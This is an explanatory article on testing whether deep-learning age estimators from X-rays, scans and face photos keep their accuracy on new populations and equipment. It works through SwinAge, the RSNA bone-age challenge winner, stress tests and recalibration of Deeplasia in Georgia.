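# Do deep-learning age estimators work on new populations and new equipment, and how can this be tested?

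## What an age estimator predicts and why its error can change

An age estimator is a model that takes an image of a person and returns an age in years, months or days. The image may be an X-ray of a hand or the jaws, a brain scan, an ultrasound of a fetus or a photograph of a face. Many of these models are deep neural networks, which learn from labelled examples which image features go with which age. Developers tend to collect these examples in a few places and on a few machines. Hospitals, courts and border posts then use the model on images of other people, taken on other machines, where its error can be larger than the developers reported or biased in a different direction.

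Endocrinologists use hand X-rays to judge how mature a child's bones are for the child's age. A large gap between bone age and actual age can point to early or late puberty or to a growth disorder. Forensic odontologists, dentists who work for courts and public agencies, estimate age from teeth. Their international organisation's guidelines, *Dental Age Assessment in Living Individuals* (IOFOS, 2026), describe requests from judges and agencies that cannot confirm a person's age. These requests often concern whether an asylum seeker without papers is under 18, but they can also concern a school grade, an age group in sport, criminal responsibility or social security. Some websites use a model to estimate from a selfie whether a visitor is old enough, instead of asking for an identity document.

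These users do not all need the same quantity. Chronological age, the time since birth, is the age that laws refer to. Bone age is the maturity of the skeleton, which a doctor reads by comparing an X-ray with a reference atlas, a set of standard images that each carry an age. A healthy ten-year-old can have a bone age of nine or eleven. Endocrinologists look for this difference. Forensic experts, as IOFOS's *Bone Age Assessment* (2026) defines their use of bone age, use it to approximate chronological age, so for a court the difference is an error. A network trained on atlas readings estimates bone age, and its estimates can match those readings closely but still differ from chronological age by a year.

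### How a network comes to return an age

SwinAge, an age estimator for India's national identity system, Aadhaar, shows the usual steps. In *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems*, Athar, Koner and colleagues (2026) trained it on 1.45 million enrolment photographs, each paired with the date of birth on the person's record. In Aadhaar, which holds about 1.5 billion identities, SwinAge flags enrolments in which the face doesn't match the declared age, so that an official can check them.

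First, a program finds the face and marks five points: the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. It then rotates and scales the picture until those points sit in standard positions in a square of 112 by 112 pixels. The network turns the square into a single number using millions of adjustable weights. The training program compares that number with the label, computes a penalty for the difference, works out which small change to each weight would have lowered the penalty, and makes those changes. Athar and colleagues repeated this 80,000 times, using 512 photographs each time. They kept 28.9 million weights from an earlier face-recognition network fixed and trained only the remaining 7.1 million, which convert facial features into an age.

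The choice of penalty affects who gets a wrong age. SwinAge's penalty starts as the squared error, (estimate − label)²/2. During training it shifts towards 1 − exp(−(estimate − label)²/18), which levels off once the error is well beyond three years, so a mistyped birth year has only a limited effect on the weights. Under a plain squared-error penalty, the best possible estimate for an image is the average age of the people in the training set whose images look like it, so a person's estimate depends partly on who was in that set.

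### Scoring the estimates

A tester compares each estimate with a reference label, which is either a documented age or an expert's reading. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the error, regardless of direction. The mean signed error is the average of the estimate minus the reference label, so it is positive when the model overestimates age on average. If a model overestimates one person's age by two years and underestimates another's by two years, its MAE is two years and its mean signed error is zero. When a legal age threshold is at stake, the false-adult rate matters more than either measure. This is the share of minors whom the model places at or above the threshold.

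SwinAge has a mean absolute error of 2.94 years on 283,515 test photographs, and it estimates 5.67% of the declared minors among them to be 18 or older. Those minors include infants, who are rarely mistaken for adults, so the rate would be higher in a test restricted to ages near 18, as Athar and colleagues acknowledge.

Their test photographs show different people from the training photographs but come from the same enrolment system, so the test is internal. External validation uses data from a source that had no part in training or tuning. SwinFace, the published network on which SwinAge builds, was in effect tested externally. Before any training on Indian enrolment photographs, its MAE on the same test set was 6.99 years. External validation is uncommon in forensic work. Bugelli, Calabrò and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence in forensic age assessment*, reviewed 48 studies published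 up to March 2026 and counted six that used it. Another 37 split one dataset into training and test parts, or rotated the parts between the two roles.

### Four causes of a changed error

The increase in error from 2.94 to 6.99 years could have several causes, because SwinFace's original data and the Indian photographs differ in several ways at once. The new group may have a different mix of ages, and its members may develop or age at a different pace. The equipment or the processing between the camera and the network may also differ. The reference labels may come from another kind of record or another reader, which would change the measured error without changing the estimates.

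A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. A population shift comes from the people, including their ages, growth, health or ancestry, while an acquisition shift comes from the machine, its settings, the operator or the lighting. The remedies differ because a clinic can change its scanner settings but not how fast its patients grow.

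### The mix of ages

A mix of ages that differs from the training data can bias an estimator even when the new people look exactly like training people of the same age. In work on skeletons, the anthropologists Bocquet-Appel and Masset argued in 1982 that age estimates tend to reproduce the age structure of the reference collection used to develop the method, an effect later called age mimicry. Navitainuck, Vach and colleagues (2024), in *Osteological age-at-death estimation in an archaeological sample avoiding age-mimicry*, report that age mimicry can explain differences of 15 years or more in the mean age that different methods give for the same archaeological sample.

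The mechanism needs only a little algebra. Suppose the training ages have mean m and variance t². Suppose also that an image, once the network has extracted everything useful from it, amounts to a reading x = a + e, where a is the person's true age and e is noise with mean zero and variance s², unrelated to age. The noise covers blur and bad lighting, and also the real differences between people of the same age. Consider rules of the form

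estimate = m + k(x − m).

With k = 1 the network takes the reading at face value. With k = 0 it ignores the image and answers m for everybody. For a person aged a the error is ke − (1 − k)(a − m), and the average of its square over the training set is

k²s² + (1 − k)²t².

This is smallest where its derivative with respect to k is zero, which happens when ks² = (1 − k)t². Hence

k = t²/(t² + s²).

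If ages and noise both follow bell curves, no other rule, straight or curved, has a lower average squared error than the least-squares rule. Averaged over the noise, its estimate for a person aged a is a + (1 − k)(m − a), where m is the mean age in the training data. The rule therefore shifts estimates towards that mean, and the shift is larger for people whose ages are further from it. Noisy images make k smaller, which increases the shift.

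If m = 20, t = 3 and s = 1.5, all in years, then k = 9/11.25 = 0.8. A 16-year-old is four years below the training mean, and the rule moves the average estimate a fifth of the way to that mean, to 16.8. The standard deviation of 16-year-olds' estimates is ks = 1.2 years, so the threshold of 18 is one standard deviation above their average. About 16% of a bell curve lies above that point, so about 16% of 16-year-olds are classified as adults.

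An internal test with the same mix of ages would not reveal this unless the tester broke the results down by age. In the example, the MAE is about 1.07 years, and the mean signed error is zero because the rule's overestimates and underestimates cancel out. The same formulas give the result for a 16-year-old when something changes.

| What changes | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Share called adult |
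|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.8 | 1.2 | 16% |
| Training ages average 14 instead of 20 | 15.6 | 1.2 | 2% |
| The population matures one year earlier | 17.6 | 1.2 | 37% |
| New equipment raises the noise s from 1.5 to 2.5 years | 16.8 | 2.0 | 27% |

In the last two rows, the trained model is unchanged, with k = 0.8. If a population matures one year earlier, the reading for a 16-year-old centres on 17, and the average estimate becomes 20 + 0.8 × (17 − 20) = 17.6. A machine that made every image look one year older would produce the same figures, so the size and direction of the error alone cannot distinguish earlier maturation from a difference in equipment.

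Regression methods other than neural networks also pull predictions towards the mean. In *A Systematic Bias of Machine Learning Regression Models and Its Correction*, Lee and Chen (2024) tested four standard methods on simulated data, and all four predicted too high for low values and too low for high ones. In one simulated test of kernel ridge regression, a common way of fitting curves, the slope of predictions against true values differed from the ideal of 1 by 0.39. When they added a constraint to the fitting, this difference fell to 0.12, but the typical error (the root of the mean squared error) rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

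Age estimates from face photographs also tend to be too high for young people and too low for older people. When Athar and colleagues retrained and tested their model on AgeDB, a public collection of celebrity pictures, its mean signed error was −0.08 years. But it overestimated the ages of people under 20 by 4.77 years on average and underestimated those of people 60 and over by 3.74 years. On the Indian enrolment photographs, the mean errors for these two groups were +0.30 and −2.23 years. The small error among the young fits the formula, since children's faces change fast and noise therefore affects the estimates less. The MAE was 0.75 years for children up to age five and about 4 years for people past 45.

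Several remedies exist, but each has a drawback. Brain-scan researchers often fit a line relating the brain-age gap (the age predicted from the scan minus chronological age) to chronological age, then subtract the gap that the line predicts for a person of that age. *Brain Age Estimation From MRI Using Cascade Networks with Ranking Loss* (2021) points out that this correction requires the chronological age, which is what the estimator is supposed to find. A hospital can still use the corrected gap to study disease because it knows its patients' dates of birth, but a border official can't use the correction to estimate the age of an applicant who has no documents.

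One can also reverse the pull using only m and k, by computing m + (estimate − m)/k. In the worked example, this brings the average estimate for 16-year-olds back to 16 and lowers the share of them called adult from 16% to 9%. But the scatter grows from 1.2 to 1.5 years, and the share of 20-year-olds called minors rises from 5% to 9%. Navitainuck and colleagues favour a more thorough approach, which uses the reference sample only to describe how a bodily trait varies at each age, then combines that description with an age distribution suited to the group under study. This requires a judgement about how old the group is likely to be, which is a research question for a medieval cemetery but may be the point in dispute for asylum applicants.

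### The pace of development

Dentists and anthropologists disagree about how large the real differences in pace are. Much of the disagreement is about a method that Demirjian and colleagues published in 1973. A dentist looks at a panoramic radiograph, a single X-ray showing all the teeth and both jaws, and assigns each of seven lower left teeth to one of eight stages of formation. The stages add up to a maturity score, and a table based on French-Canadian children converts the score into an age.

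Esan and colleagues (2017), in *The Demirjian versus the Willems method for dental age estimation*, pooled published tests of the Demirjian method on 14,109 children. The method overestimated age by an average of 0.62 years in boys and 0.72 years in girls, and results varied between studies far more than chance would explain. They concluded that work requiring the highest accuracy needs standards made for each population. A later survey, *Panoramic radiograph–based dental age estimation in children and adolescents using multi-tooth methods*, gives this conclusion some support. In studies from 2020 to 2025, the typical overestimate ranged from about 0.55 to 1.46 years in countries as far apart as Croatia, Argentina and India, while in one Chinese sample the method underestimated boys' ages by 0.51 years.

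These figures may instead reflect a fault in the French-Canadian table, since it overestimates the ages of children in most of the world. Willems and colleagues recalculated the scores from Belgian children, and in the pooled tests of Esan and colleagues the Willems version overestimated age by only 0.26 years in boys and 0.29 in girls, with no further adjustment for each country. The original table also stops at 16, when all seven teeth are complete, so it underestimates the ages of older teenagers. In the pooled results, it overestimated the age of 13-year-old boys by 1.08 years and underestimated that of 17-year-old boys by 1.95 years. Two samples from the same town would therefore seem to develop at different speeds if one held mostly 13-year-olds and the other mostly 17-year-olds.

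Rodriguez, Cucina and colleagues (2021), in *A critical test of twelve methods for estimating age using radiographic staging*, applied 12 dental methods to panoramic radiographs of 182 children aged 6 to 15 (110 girls and 72 boys) from Mérida, Yucatán, Mexico. None of the methods was derived from a Mexican sample. Some still performed very well, and those built on one narrow group did no better or worse than those built on broad international samples. If ancestry or local conditions mattered greatly, one would expect all 12 methods to do poorly, or the broadly based ones to do better on these children.

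Statistical factors did seem to matter: which scoring scheme a method used, whether it included the third molar (the wisdom tooth), whether its reference sample cut off at certain ages or bunched around them, and how it calculated an age from the scores. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that tests of this kind may be a poor way to detect population differences. However, their study compared no Mexican method, so it cannot show how much a local standard would have helped, and 182 children from one city are too few to rule out a modest difference.

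The Rotterdam study *Ancestry and dental development* (Dhamo, Kragt and colleagues, 2017) comes closer to isolating ancestry because it holds most other factors constant. It examined 3,600 children from a single birth cohort, nearly all close to 9.8 years old. One examiner scored every radiograph, and the main analysis used one standard, so differences between groups could not come from the mix of ages or the method. After adjustment for missing teeth, height, body mass index and tooth decay, dental development was ahead of that of Dutch children by 0.22 years in children of Turkish descent, 0.18 years in children of Moroccan descent and 0.27 years in children of Dutch Antillean descent. The differences for Cape Verdean and Surinamese Hindustani children were too small to distinguish from chance.

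Dental age differed between ancestry groups by around 0.2 years. The choice of standard changed the same children's estimates by much more. Their mean dental age was 10.33 years by a Dutch standard, 10.59 by an international one and 11.21 by the French-Canadian one. Even the Dutch standard overestimated the Dutch children's ages by almost half a year, about twice the typical gap between ancestry groups. If a gap of 0.2 years also held at age 16, it would raise the share of 16-year-olds classified as adults in the worked example from 16% to 19%. A shift of 0.88 years, the difference between the Dutch and French-Canadian standards, would raise it to 34%.

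Ancestry and environment are harder to separate. In Rotterdam, adjusting for body size and the other covariates shrank most of the gaps, and the gap for Cape Verdean children fell from 0.11 years to almost nothing. This suggests that growth and living conditions account for part of the differences that seem to come from ancestry. However, *Malnutrition Has No Effect on the Timing of Human Tooth Formation* (Elamin and Liversidge, 2013) provides evidence against a strong role for nutrition. It compared 474 malnourished people aged 2 to 22 in Khartoum, Sudan, with 799 well-nourished ones. Esan and colleagues cite other work that did find a delay, and they consider the question unresolved.

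The third molar is the relevant tooth for the legal threshold of 18 because it is the only one still forming at that age. In *A radiographic study of the mandibular third molar root development*, Liversidge, Peariasamy and colleagues staged this tooth in 4,555 radiographs of people aged 10 to 25 from sub-Saharan Africa, Malaysia, Japan, and the White and Bangladeshi communities in London. The groups differed in average timing, and a separate model for each group fitted best statistically. But people within a group varied so much that the separate models barely changed the range of plausible ages for a male, and changed it only somewhat for a female. They judged it more important for a reference sample to have a wide and even spread of ages than to come from the same population as the person being assessed.

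Refitting a method on local children often reduces its error. One study reviewed in *Dental age estimation in forensic odontology* (Lakhaouaja and García Navarro, 2026) adapted a formula by Cameriere to its own population and cut the error from −0.59 years to within about 0.1. Such an improvement doesn't prove that the local children are different, because a refit removes every constant error at once, whether it came from ancestry, diet, the ages in the original sample or the arithmetic of the original method. On present evidence, the statistical causes explain more of the apparent differences between populations than ancestry does. The same caution applies to a neural network that performs poorly abroad, since its training set serves as the reference sample.

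### Equipment and image handling

A machine, an operator and a chain of software produce the image that the network receives, and each can change the image even if the person stays the same. The software alone can affect the error substantially. Athar and colleagues trained the same network on the same photographs with different ways of aligning the face. The MAE was 2.94 years with five-point alignment and 3.77 with no alignment. A third method, which bends the picture around the centre of the face, gave 3.88, worse than no alignment. With a different network, FP-Age, the third method was best, at 3.06 years against 3.16 for five-point alignment and 3.51 for none.

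In these trials, Athar and colleagues retrained the network for each kind of alignment. A finished model is not retrained when it is used at a new site. If the local software crops or rotates images in ways that were absent from the training data, the model's error could well rise by more than the 0.8-year difference between aligned and unaligned faces.

An acquisition shift can also make errors larger without changing the mean signed error. In the worked example, noisier equipment left the average estimate for 16-year-olds at 16.8 but raised the share classified as adults from 16% to 27%, only because the estimates were more spread out. A tester who checked only the mean signed error on the new machine would have missed the problem.

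### The reference labels

Changing the reference label changes an age estimator's measured error without changing its estimates. In APPA-REAL, a public set of photographs, each person has two labels, their real age and the age that human viewers guessed. SwinAge's MAE on this set was 4.75 years against the real ages and 4.22 years against the guessed ages, so its estimates were somewhat closer to how old people looked than to how old they were.

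Experts can read the same image differently. In Rotterdam, two examiners independently staged the same 100 radiographs, and their agreement ranged from 0.65 to 0.80 depending on the tooth, where 1 is perfect agreement. Readers in different hospitals can also differ systematically, so a model may seem to fail in one country because experts there read the atlas differently. If a tester used dental age as the reference label, switching from the Dutch to the French-Canadian standard would also shift a model's mean signed error by 0.88 years, even with the same children and the same estimates.

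Documented ages are a more reliable reference, provided the documents are right. The Indian photographs are labelled with declared dates of birth, and SwinAge is meant to detect false declarations. Its MAE of 2.94 years therefore measures agreement with the records, including any wrong ones. Athar and colleagues recommend that testers report results separately by the source of the date of birth and check whether repeated enrolments of the same person agree with one another.

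## A prize-winning bone-age model tested on outside images

In 2017 the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) held a contest for models that estimate bone age from an X-ray of a child's hand. Entrants received 12,611 radiographs from two US hospitals for training and 1,425 for validation, and the organisers ranked them by their error on another 200. *The RSNA Pediatric Bone Age Machine Learning Challenge* (2018) reports that 260 individuals or teams registered and that the best entry had a mean absolute error (MAE) of 4.2 months. RSNA identified the winners as Mark Cicero and Alexander Bilbily, two radiology trainees at the University of Toronto, who founded the company 16 Bit to distribute their model. Researchers in several countries, including Turkey, have since used the contest's images in their own bone-age studies.

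### The winning network and its labels

The network takes a greyscale X-ray of 500 by 500 pixels and the child's sex. It needs the sex because girls' skeletons mature earlier, so the same X-ray corresponds to different bone ages in a girl and a boy. An existing image-recognition network, Inception V3, turns the image into a list of features, and a small layer of 32 units processes the sex. The model joins the two results and passes them through two layers of 1,000 units each, which return an age in months. Cicero and Bilbily trained on the original images and altered copies of them. Their entry averaged the estimates of five networks, each applied to ten altered copies of the X-ray.

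The labels for the training and validation images came from routine radiology reports, according to *Decoding the Past* (2026), a later study that used the same images. The 200 test images, of 100 boys and 100 girls at Stanford, had better labels because six people read each one. All the readers worked from the Greulich and Pyle atlas. The University of Maryland traces this atlas to X-rays from the 1930s and 1940s of about 1,000 children in Ohio, most of them White.

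### The same average error in Los Angeles

Beheshtian, Putman and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizability and Bias in a Deep Learning Pediatric Bone Age Prediction Model*, tested the winning model on the Digital Hand Atlas, a public collection of hand X-rays from Los Angeles. Zhang, Sayre and colleagues (2009), in *Racial Differences in Growth Patterns of Children*, describe building the atlas from 1,390 X-rays of healthy Asian, African American, White and Hispanic children, from newborns to 18-year-olds. Two paediatric radiologists read each image independently, without knowing the child's age.

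Beheshtian and colleagues tested the model on the 1,202 images with complete clinical data, 614 of boys and 588 of girls. Its MAE was 6.9 months on these images, compared with 6.8 months on the contest's validation images, a difference that chance could easily explain. They concluded that the model generalised well.

However, the labels in the two sets were not equally reliable, and this may have hidden a loss of accuracy. The winning entry had an error of only 4.2 months on the 200 test images with six readings each. *Accuracy and self-validation of automated bone age determination* puts the standard deviation of a single reading at 0.52 to 0.68 years, enough to account for most of a good program's measured error. If the reader's error and the model's error are independent, their squares add:

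(measured error)² = (model's own error)² + (label error)²,

with each error expressed as a standard deviation. In a bell curve the MAE is about 0.8 times the standard deviation, so MAEs of 4.2 and 6.8 months correspond to standard deviations of about 5.3 and 8.5 months. Extra label scatter of √(8.5² − 5.3²), or roughly 6.7 months (0.56 years), would explain the whole difference between the contest's test and validation images.

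The Los Angeles readings were more consistent. *Validation and Reference Values of Automated Bone Age Determination for Four Ethnicities* gives the typical difference between the two readers as 0.63 years, which implies a scatter of 0.63/√2 = 0.45 years, or 5.3 months, for a single reading. Averaging the two readings reduces the scatter to 5.3/√2, or about 3.8 months. Removing that from the measured error leaves an MAE of about 6.2 months for the model itself, more than the 4.2 months in the contest. By this rough calculation, the model lost accuracy in Los Angeles, and the noisier contest labels concealed the loss. Some of the loss may come from a consistent difference in how the two hospitals use the atlas, which the calculation can't separate from the model's error.

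Individual labels could also be far off. For the same validation study, experts reread 15 Los Angeles images whose original readings disagreed strongly with BoneXpert, an automated bone-age program. In 12 cases, the new reading was closer to the program's estimate than to the original reading.

### Errors that change a diagnosis

Beheshtian and colleagues also counted clinically significant errors, those that would have changed the diagnosis. *16Bit Deep Learning Bone Age Model (RSNA Pediatric Bone Age Challenge winner)* (Santomartino, Putman and colleagues, 2025) gives the diagnostic rule that development is delayed or advanced if bone age is more than two standard deviations from chronological age by the Greulich and Pyle standards. A two-month error can therefore change the diagnosis of a child near one of these limits, even though a ten-month error may not matter for a child in the middle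 of the range.

The model made 194 such errors in the 1,202 Los Angeles images, or 16%. All the children were healthy, so this rate does not measure the share of growth disorders that a hospital would miss. The contest's validation set has no comparable rate because its images came without chronological ages.

On the validation images, the MAE was larger for girls than for boys. On the Los Angeles images, it varied with age and with Tanner stage, a five-step scale of the physical signs of puberty. Age and Tanner stage rise together, so these two results are partly the same finding. Paul Yi, who led the work, told the University of Maryland that the rate of clinically significant errors was higher in girls, in the very young and in those close to adulthood. One plausible cause of the age differences is the training data. *Decoding the Past* shows that ages 10 to 16 are the most common in it,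 so a network has fewer examples of the youngest and oldest children to learn from, and its estimates for them are pulled most strongly towards the training mean.

The evidence on race and ethnicity is weaker. The rate of clinically significant errors was 20% for Black children, 17% for Hispanic children and 14% for White children. The University of Maryland calls these differences borderline significant. The Los Angeles collection divides its images evenly among four groups, so each had about 300 children in this test. At that size, the six-point gap between Black and White children has a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 12 points, which is compatible with no difference or with a rate nearly twice as high for Black children. Dividing each group by sex and four age bands would leave fewer than 40 children in each subgroup.

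BoneXpert, a different program, showed a similar gap on the same collection, which is some reason to take the gap seriously. Its estimates for African American children were higher than the radiologists' readings by an average of 0.27 years in boys and 0.22 years in girls, while its average differences for the other groups were between −0.13 and +0.16 years. However, the radiologists could equally have read the African American children's X-rays too low.

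Comparing a model with radiologists' readings cannot reveal another population difference, which is how far bone age departs from chronological age. Zhang and colleagues found that bone age exceeded chronological age in Asian and Hispanic children, especially in girls aged 10 to 13 and boys aged 11 to 15. BoneXpert's estimates were about a year above chronological age in those older than 12. If a model matches the radiologist's reading for such a child, its error in this test is zero, even though its estimate is a year above the child's age.

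### Changing the image and keeping the child

An outside dataset changes the children and the equipment at once. In a 2024 follow-up, the same group ran what it called a computational stress test, altering each of the contest's 1,425 validation images and the 1,202 from Los Angeles to imitate differences between clinics. The group rotated and flipped the images, changed brightness and contrast, swapped black and white, lowered the resolution, and added the "L" or "R" marker that radiographers use to show which hand it is. The child and the label stay the same, so any change in the error must come from the alterations.

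*Stress Testing Deep Learning Models*, a summary of the paper, reports that 15 of 21 alterations significantly increased the error. Drastic changes had the largest effects. Turning the Los Angeles images upside down lowered the average estimate from 135.2 to 97.8 months and raised the MAE from 6.9 to 45.2 months, according to AuntMinnie's *New study questions reliability of bone age AI* (2022), which covered the conference where Samantha Santomartino first presented the results. A representative of 16 Bit asked there how often such images occur in practice. Santomartino conceded that some of the changes were extreme, but said that rotated or overexposed images are not uncommon and that milder changes had also affected both the error and the diagnoses.

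Three of the mildest changes, flipping the image left to right, adjusting the contrast and adding an "L" marker, made no significant difference to the error on the contest's own images, but all three raised it on the Los Angeles images. The experiment did not isolate the reason. The network had probably learned to tolerate such changes only in images similar to those it was trained on. Its training images came from the same two hospitals as the validation images, with their own markers, exposures and cropping, and the training procedure added altered copies of them. A Los Angeles radiograph already differed from these in several small ways. The network could handle those differences alone, as the 6.9-month error suggests, and it could handle a flip or a new marker on a familiar image, but the combination probably took the image outside the range in which its estimates were stable.

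Chance may explain part of the pattern. A result that is significant in one set but not in the other does not prove that the effects differ, and with 21 alterations, a few results will wrongly reach or miss significance.

Even so, the design shows that two separate tests can miss a failure that appears when they are combined. A tester who ran the model only on unaltered outside images would have approved it, as would one who tried flips, contrast changes and markers only on images from the home hospitals. Altering the home hospitals' images isolates an acquisition shift, and imaging different populations on the same machine would isolate a population shift. A hospital that buys the model faces both shifts at once, so it also needs a test on altered images of the new population.

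### Newer models under similar tests

These results describe a 2017 model from 16 Bit, which has since moved to a paid product, Physis. The version the group tested is no longer publicly available. Later networks have lower errors, but accuracy still drops outside the contest data. Bram, Pareek and colleagues (2026), in *Precise and accurate automated assessment of skeletal age from hand radiographs*, trained a newer type of network, ConvNeXt, on the same 12,611 images. Its MAE was 3.68 months on the contest's test images, 4.82 months on images from their own hospital and 5.66 months on the Los Angeles collection. The Los Angeles labels are based on two readings instead of six. Given the reader scatter calculated above, that difference alone would raise the MAE from 3.68 to about 4.4 months, less than half of the increase to 5.66.

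Bram and colleagues reduced the Los Angeles error to 4.65 months with a second model, trained further on another public dataset and given the child's chronological age as an extra input. Chronological age is a good estimate of bone age in healthy children, so the improvement may be smaller in children with growth disorders. The model is also unusable when the chronological age is in doubt.

Training a model on altered images seems to help it handle the same alterations. Horst, Erickson and Faghani (2024), in *Iterations on a Classic*, applied random flips, rotations, shifts, contrast changes and noise during training, then applied the same changes to the contest's validation images. The MAE was 5.6 months, lower than the 2017 winner's 6.8 months on unaltered versions of those images. However, they used no outside images, on which the older model had no longer tolerated mild changes.

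Matsuoka, Farina and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Clinical Impact of Generative Inpainting on Bone Age Estimation*, prompted OpenAI's image generator gpt-image-1 to remove labels and markers from the 2017 contest's 200 test images while preserving the anatomy, and produced three cleaned versions of each. The MAE of their bone-age networks rose from 6.26 to 30.11 months, with an average overestimate of 28.41 months. After a straight-line recalibration, the MAE was still 19.55 months. This is weak evidence that the networks are fragile, because the generator had redrawn the hands and in some cases fused the growth plates, the bands of cartilage that close when a bone stops growing. The higher age estimates were therefore partly right for the altered hands, and the fault lay in the cleaning step.

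The largest recent test used chronological age as the reference label. In *Agreement between three state-of-the-art deep learning bone age estimation models*, Somasundaram, Ayyala and colleagues (2026) ran three newer models, all trained on the RSNA images, on hand X-rays of 7,189 children aged 2 to 18. The children had come to a Cincinnati hospital after injuries, and radiologists had found nothing abnormal. The table gives each model's mean signed error in months, first against the expert readings of the contest's test images and then against the Cincinnati children's actual ages.

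| Model | RSNA test images | Cincinnati, all | Black | White | Hispanic | Non-Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cincinnati Children's | +0.92 | +3.20 | +5.33 | +2.42 | +8.24 | +3.05 |
| Stanford | +0.04 | +7.03 | +9.33 | +6.22 | +11.81 | +6.89 |
| MedImageInsight | +3.7 | +4.60 | +6.20 | +3.97 | +10.17 | +4.43 |

Somasundaram and colleagues attribute the overestimates mainly to the atlas, since children today probably mature earlier than those in Ohio in the 1930s. But the atlas can't be the whole explanation, because it should have raised all three models' results by about the same amount compared with the contest images. The Stanford model's rose by 7 months and MedImageInsight's by less than one, so the models evidently respond differently to the same new images.

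The gaps between groups are much more uniform across models. Every model overestimated the age of Black children by 2 to 3 months more than that of White children, and of Hispanic children by about 5 to 6 months more than that of non-Hispanic children. These gaps are consistent with a real difference in maturity, and for Hispanic children they agree with radiologists' readings in Los Angeles, which were made without any network. But bias from the shared training images could produce the same gaps, and only 216 of the children were Hispanic. The hospital's images also allowed a natural version of the flip test, because 4,103 of them showed right hands and the models had trained on left hands. The mean signed error differed by less than a month between right and left hands, so these models seem to handle mirrored anatomy on outside images.

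Some products now reject images that they cannot read reliably, a safeguard that the stress-test group had recommended. *External Validation of Deeplasia for Automated Bone Age Assessment*, a 2026 comparison on 306 patients, shows that this can leave many images without an estimate. One commercial system, BoneView, rejected 62 radiographs. Deeplasia, a research model, read all of them and had the lowest MAE, 0.54 years in boys and 0.43 in girls, but it tended to underestimate bone age in older adolescent girls.

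*Comparative Analysis of Bone Age Estimation* (2026) reports a small test in India of Physis, 16 Bit's successor product. The test covered 74 children aged 1 to 18, again with chronological age as the reference. Physis had an MAE of 1.24 years, the best of three automated tools, but manual readings with the Greulich and Pyle atlas were more accurate, at 0.76 years. The 1.24 years can't be compared with the 6.9 months from Los Angeles, because the reference label is different. The manual readings are a fairer comparison because they cover the same children, and they suggest that the atlas alone does not account for the software's error.

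## Bone-age software used in Georgia, Turkey and South Korea

Training a new bone-age network takes thousands of labelled X-rays, which a small country may not have. Recalibration adjusts a trained model's outputs using a far smaller local sample. Rassmann, Abashishvili and colleagues (2025), in *Population-specific calibration and validation of an open-source bone age AI*, tried recalibration in Georgia with Deeplasia, a program from Bonn that averages the estimates of three networks trained on images from the RSNA contest.

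### Recalibration in Georgia

Three radiologists and four endocrinologists working in Georgia used the Greulich and Pyle atlas to estimate bone age from 400 hand X-rays of local patients, without knowing the children's ages. The team dropped 19 images that at least one reader could not assess or on which the readings differed widely, leaving 381. The reference label for each image was a weighted average of the seven readings, corrected for each reader's tendency to read higher or lower than the group, with more weight given to the more consistent readers.

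On the 260 images set aside for testing, Deeplasia had an MAE of 6.57 months. It overestimated bone age by an average of 2.85 months in girls and 5.35 months in boys. Rassmann and colleagues used the other 121 images to fit one straight line per sex from Deeplasia's estimate to the readers' label. With all values in months, the recalibrated version, Deeplasia-GE, computes

girls: new estimate = 1.032 × old estimate − 6.532

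boys: new estimate = 1.040 × old estimate − 9.860.

One girl in the study was 117 months old, and the readers gave her a bone age of 138 months. Deeplasia-GE estimated 137 months. Before correction, the estimate must have been about 139.1 months, since 1.032 × 139.1 − 6.532 ≈ 137.0. The correction is larger for boys and for younger children. For example, an original estimate of 60 months becomes 55.4 for a girl and 52.5 for a boy.

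Recalibration lowered the MAE to 5.69 months and brought the mean signed error to −0.03 months in girls and +0.58 in boys. It helped much less with the largest errors, raising the share of estimates within a year of the label from 87.7% to 88.4%, or about two more children out of 260. Recalibrating with a straight line applies the same shift and scaling to every estimate, so it can remove a consistent bias but can't correct a network that overestimates one child's bone age and underestimates a similar child's.

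### Children, readers or the model

Rassmann and colleagues attribute Deeplasia's lower accuracy in Georgia to differences in growth between Georgian and other European children. However, Georgian clinicians may also read the atlas differently from the Americans whose readings Deeplasia was trained to reproduce. Fitting the model to local readers removes the offset in either case, so neither the fitting nor the test on the 260 images can show which explanation is right, because the same seven people labelled the images for both. If they tend to underestimate bone age, Deeplasia-GE now does too, and its measured accuracy is higher as a result.

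The seven readers' average deviations from the group ranged from −3.07 to +1.55 months. This span of 4.6 months is close to the whole offset in boys, so reading habits are large enough to matter. Averaging the seven readings reduces the effect of individual habits, but not of habits the readers share, for instance from similar training.

Slower growth alone would not produce the offset, because it should lower the clinician's reading and the network's estimate alike. Growth could separate them only if the bones matured in a different pattern. For example, the small bones of the wrist might lag behind the fingers, and the network and the clinicians might give the wrist different weight.

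Part of the offset may come from Deeplasia itself. In Leipzig, where three German experts supplied the reference readings, *External Validation of Deeplasia for Automated Bone Age Assessment* found that the uncalibrated program overestimated bone age by 0.31 years (3.7 months) in boys and 0.17 years (2.0 months) in girls. The Georgian offsets are 1.6 and 0.8 months larger, differences that chance could explain. An earlier German test provides weaker evidence that the model is responsible. In *Deeplasia*, Rassmann, Keller and colleagues (2023) found an average overestimate of 1.4 months in a group made up mostly of children with genetic bone disorders.

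BoneView, a program from the French company Gleamer, gave estimates 4.1 months below the experts' readings for boys in Leipzig and 0.5 months below for girls. In *Beyond chronological age*, Schön, Meißner and colleagues (2026) tested Gleamer's BoneAge on 1,516 children in Dresden and found almost the same offsets, 3.9 months below the local radiologists' readings for boys and 0.7 months below for girls. The two hospitals had different readers and X-ray machines, so the software is the most likely source of the offsets, although German radiologists may also share a way of reading bone age.

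A better test would have Georgian and foreign readers assess the same mix of Georgian and foreign X-rays without knowing where each was taken. If Deeplasia's estimates were higher than the Georgian readings but not the foreign ones, wherever the X-rays were taken, the cause would be the readers. If they were higher than both groups' readings but only on Georgian X-rays, the cause would be the children or the equipment. If they were higher than both groups' readings on all the X-rays, that would point to Deeplasia.

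To separate the effects of the population from those of the equipment, researchers would need X-rays of healthy Georgian children with documented birth dates, taken on several machines. The uncalibrated program could then estimate their bone ages without a human reader, and researchers could compare the results with those for healthy children of the same ages elsewhere. Leipzig already has such a collection, which, like Cincinnati's, comes from children X-rayed after an injury. The 381 Georgian images are less suitable because they came from patients, many of whom had bone ages far from their actual ages.

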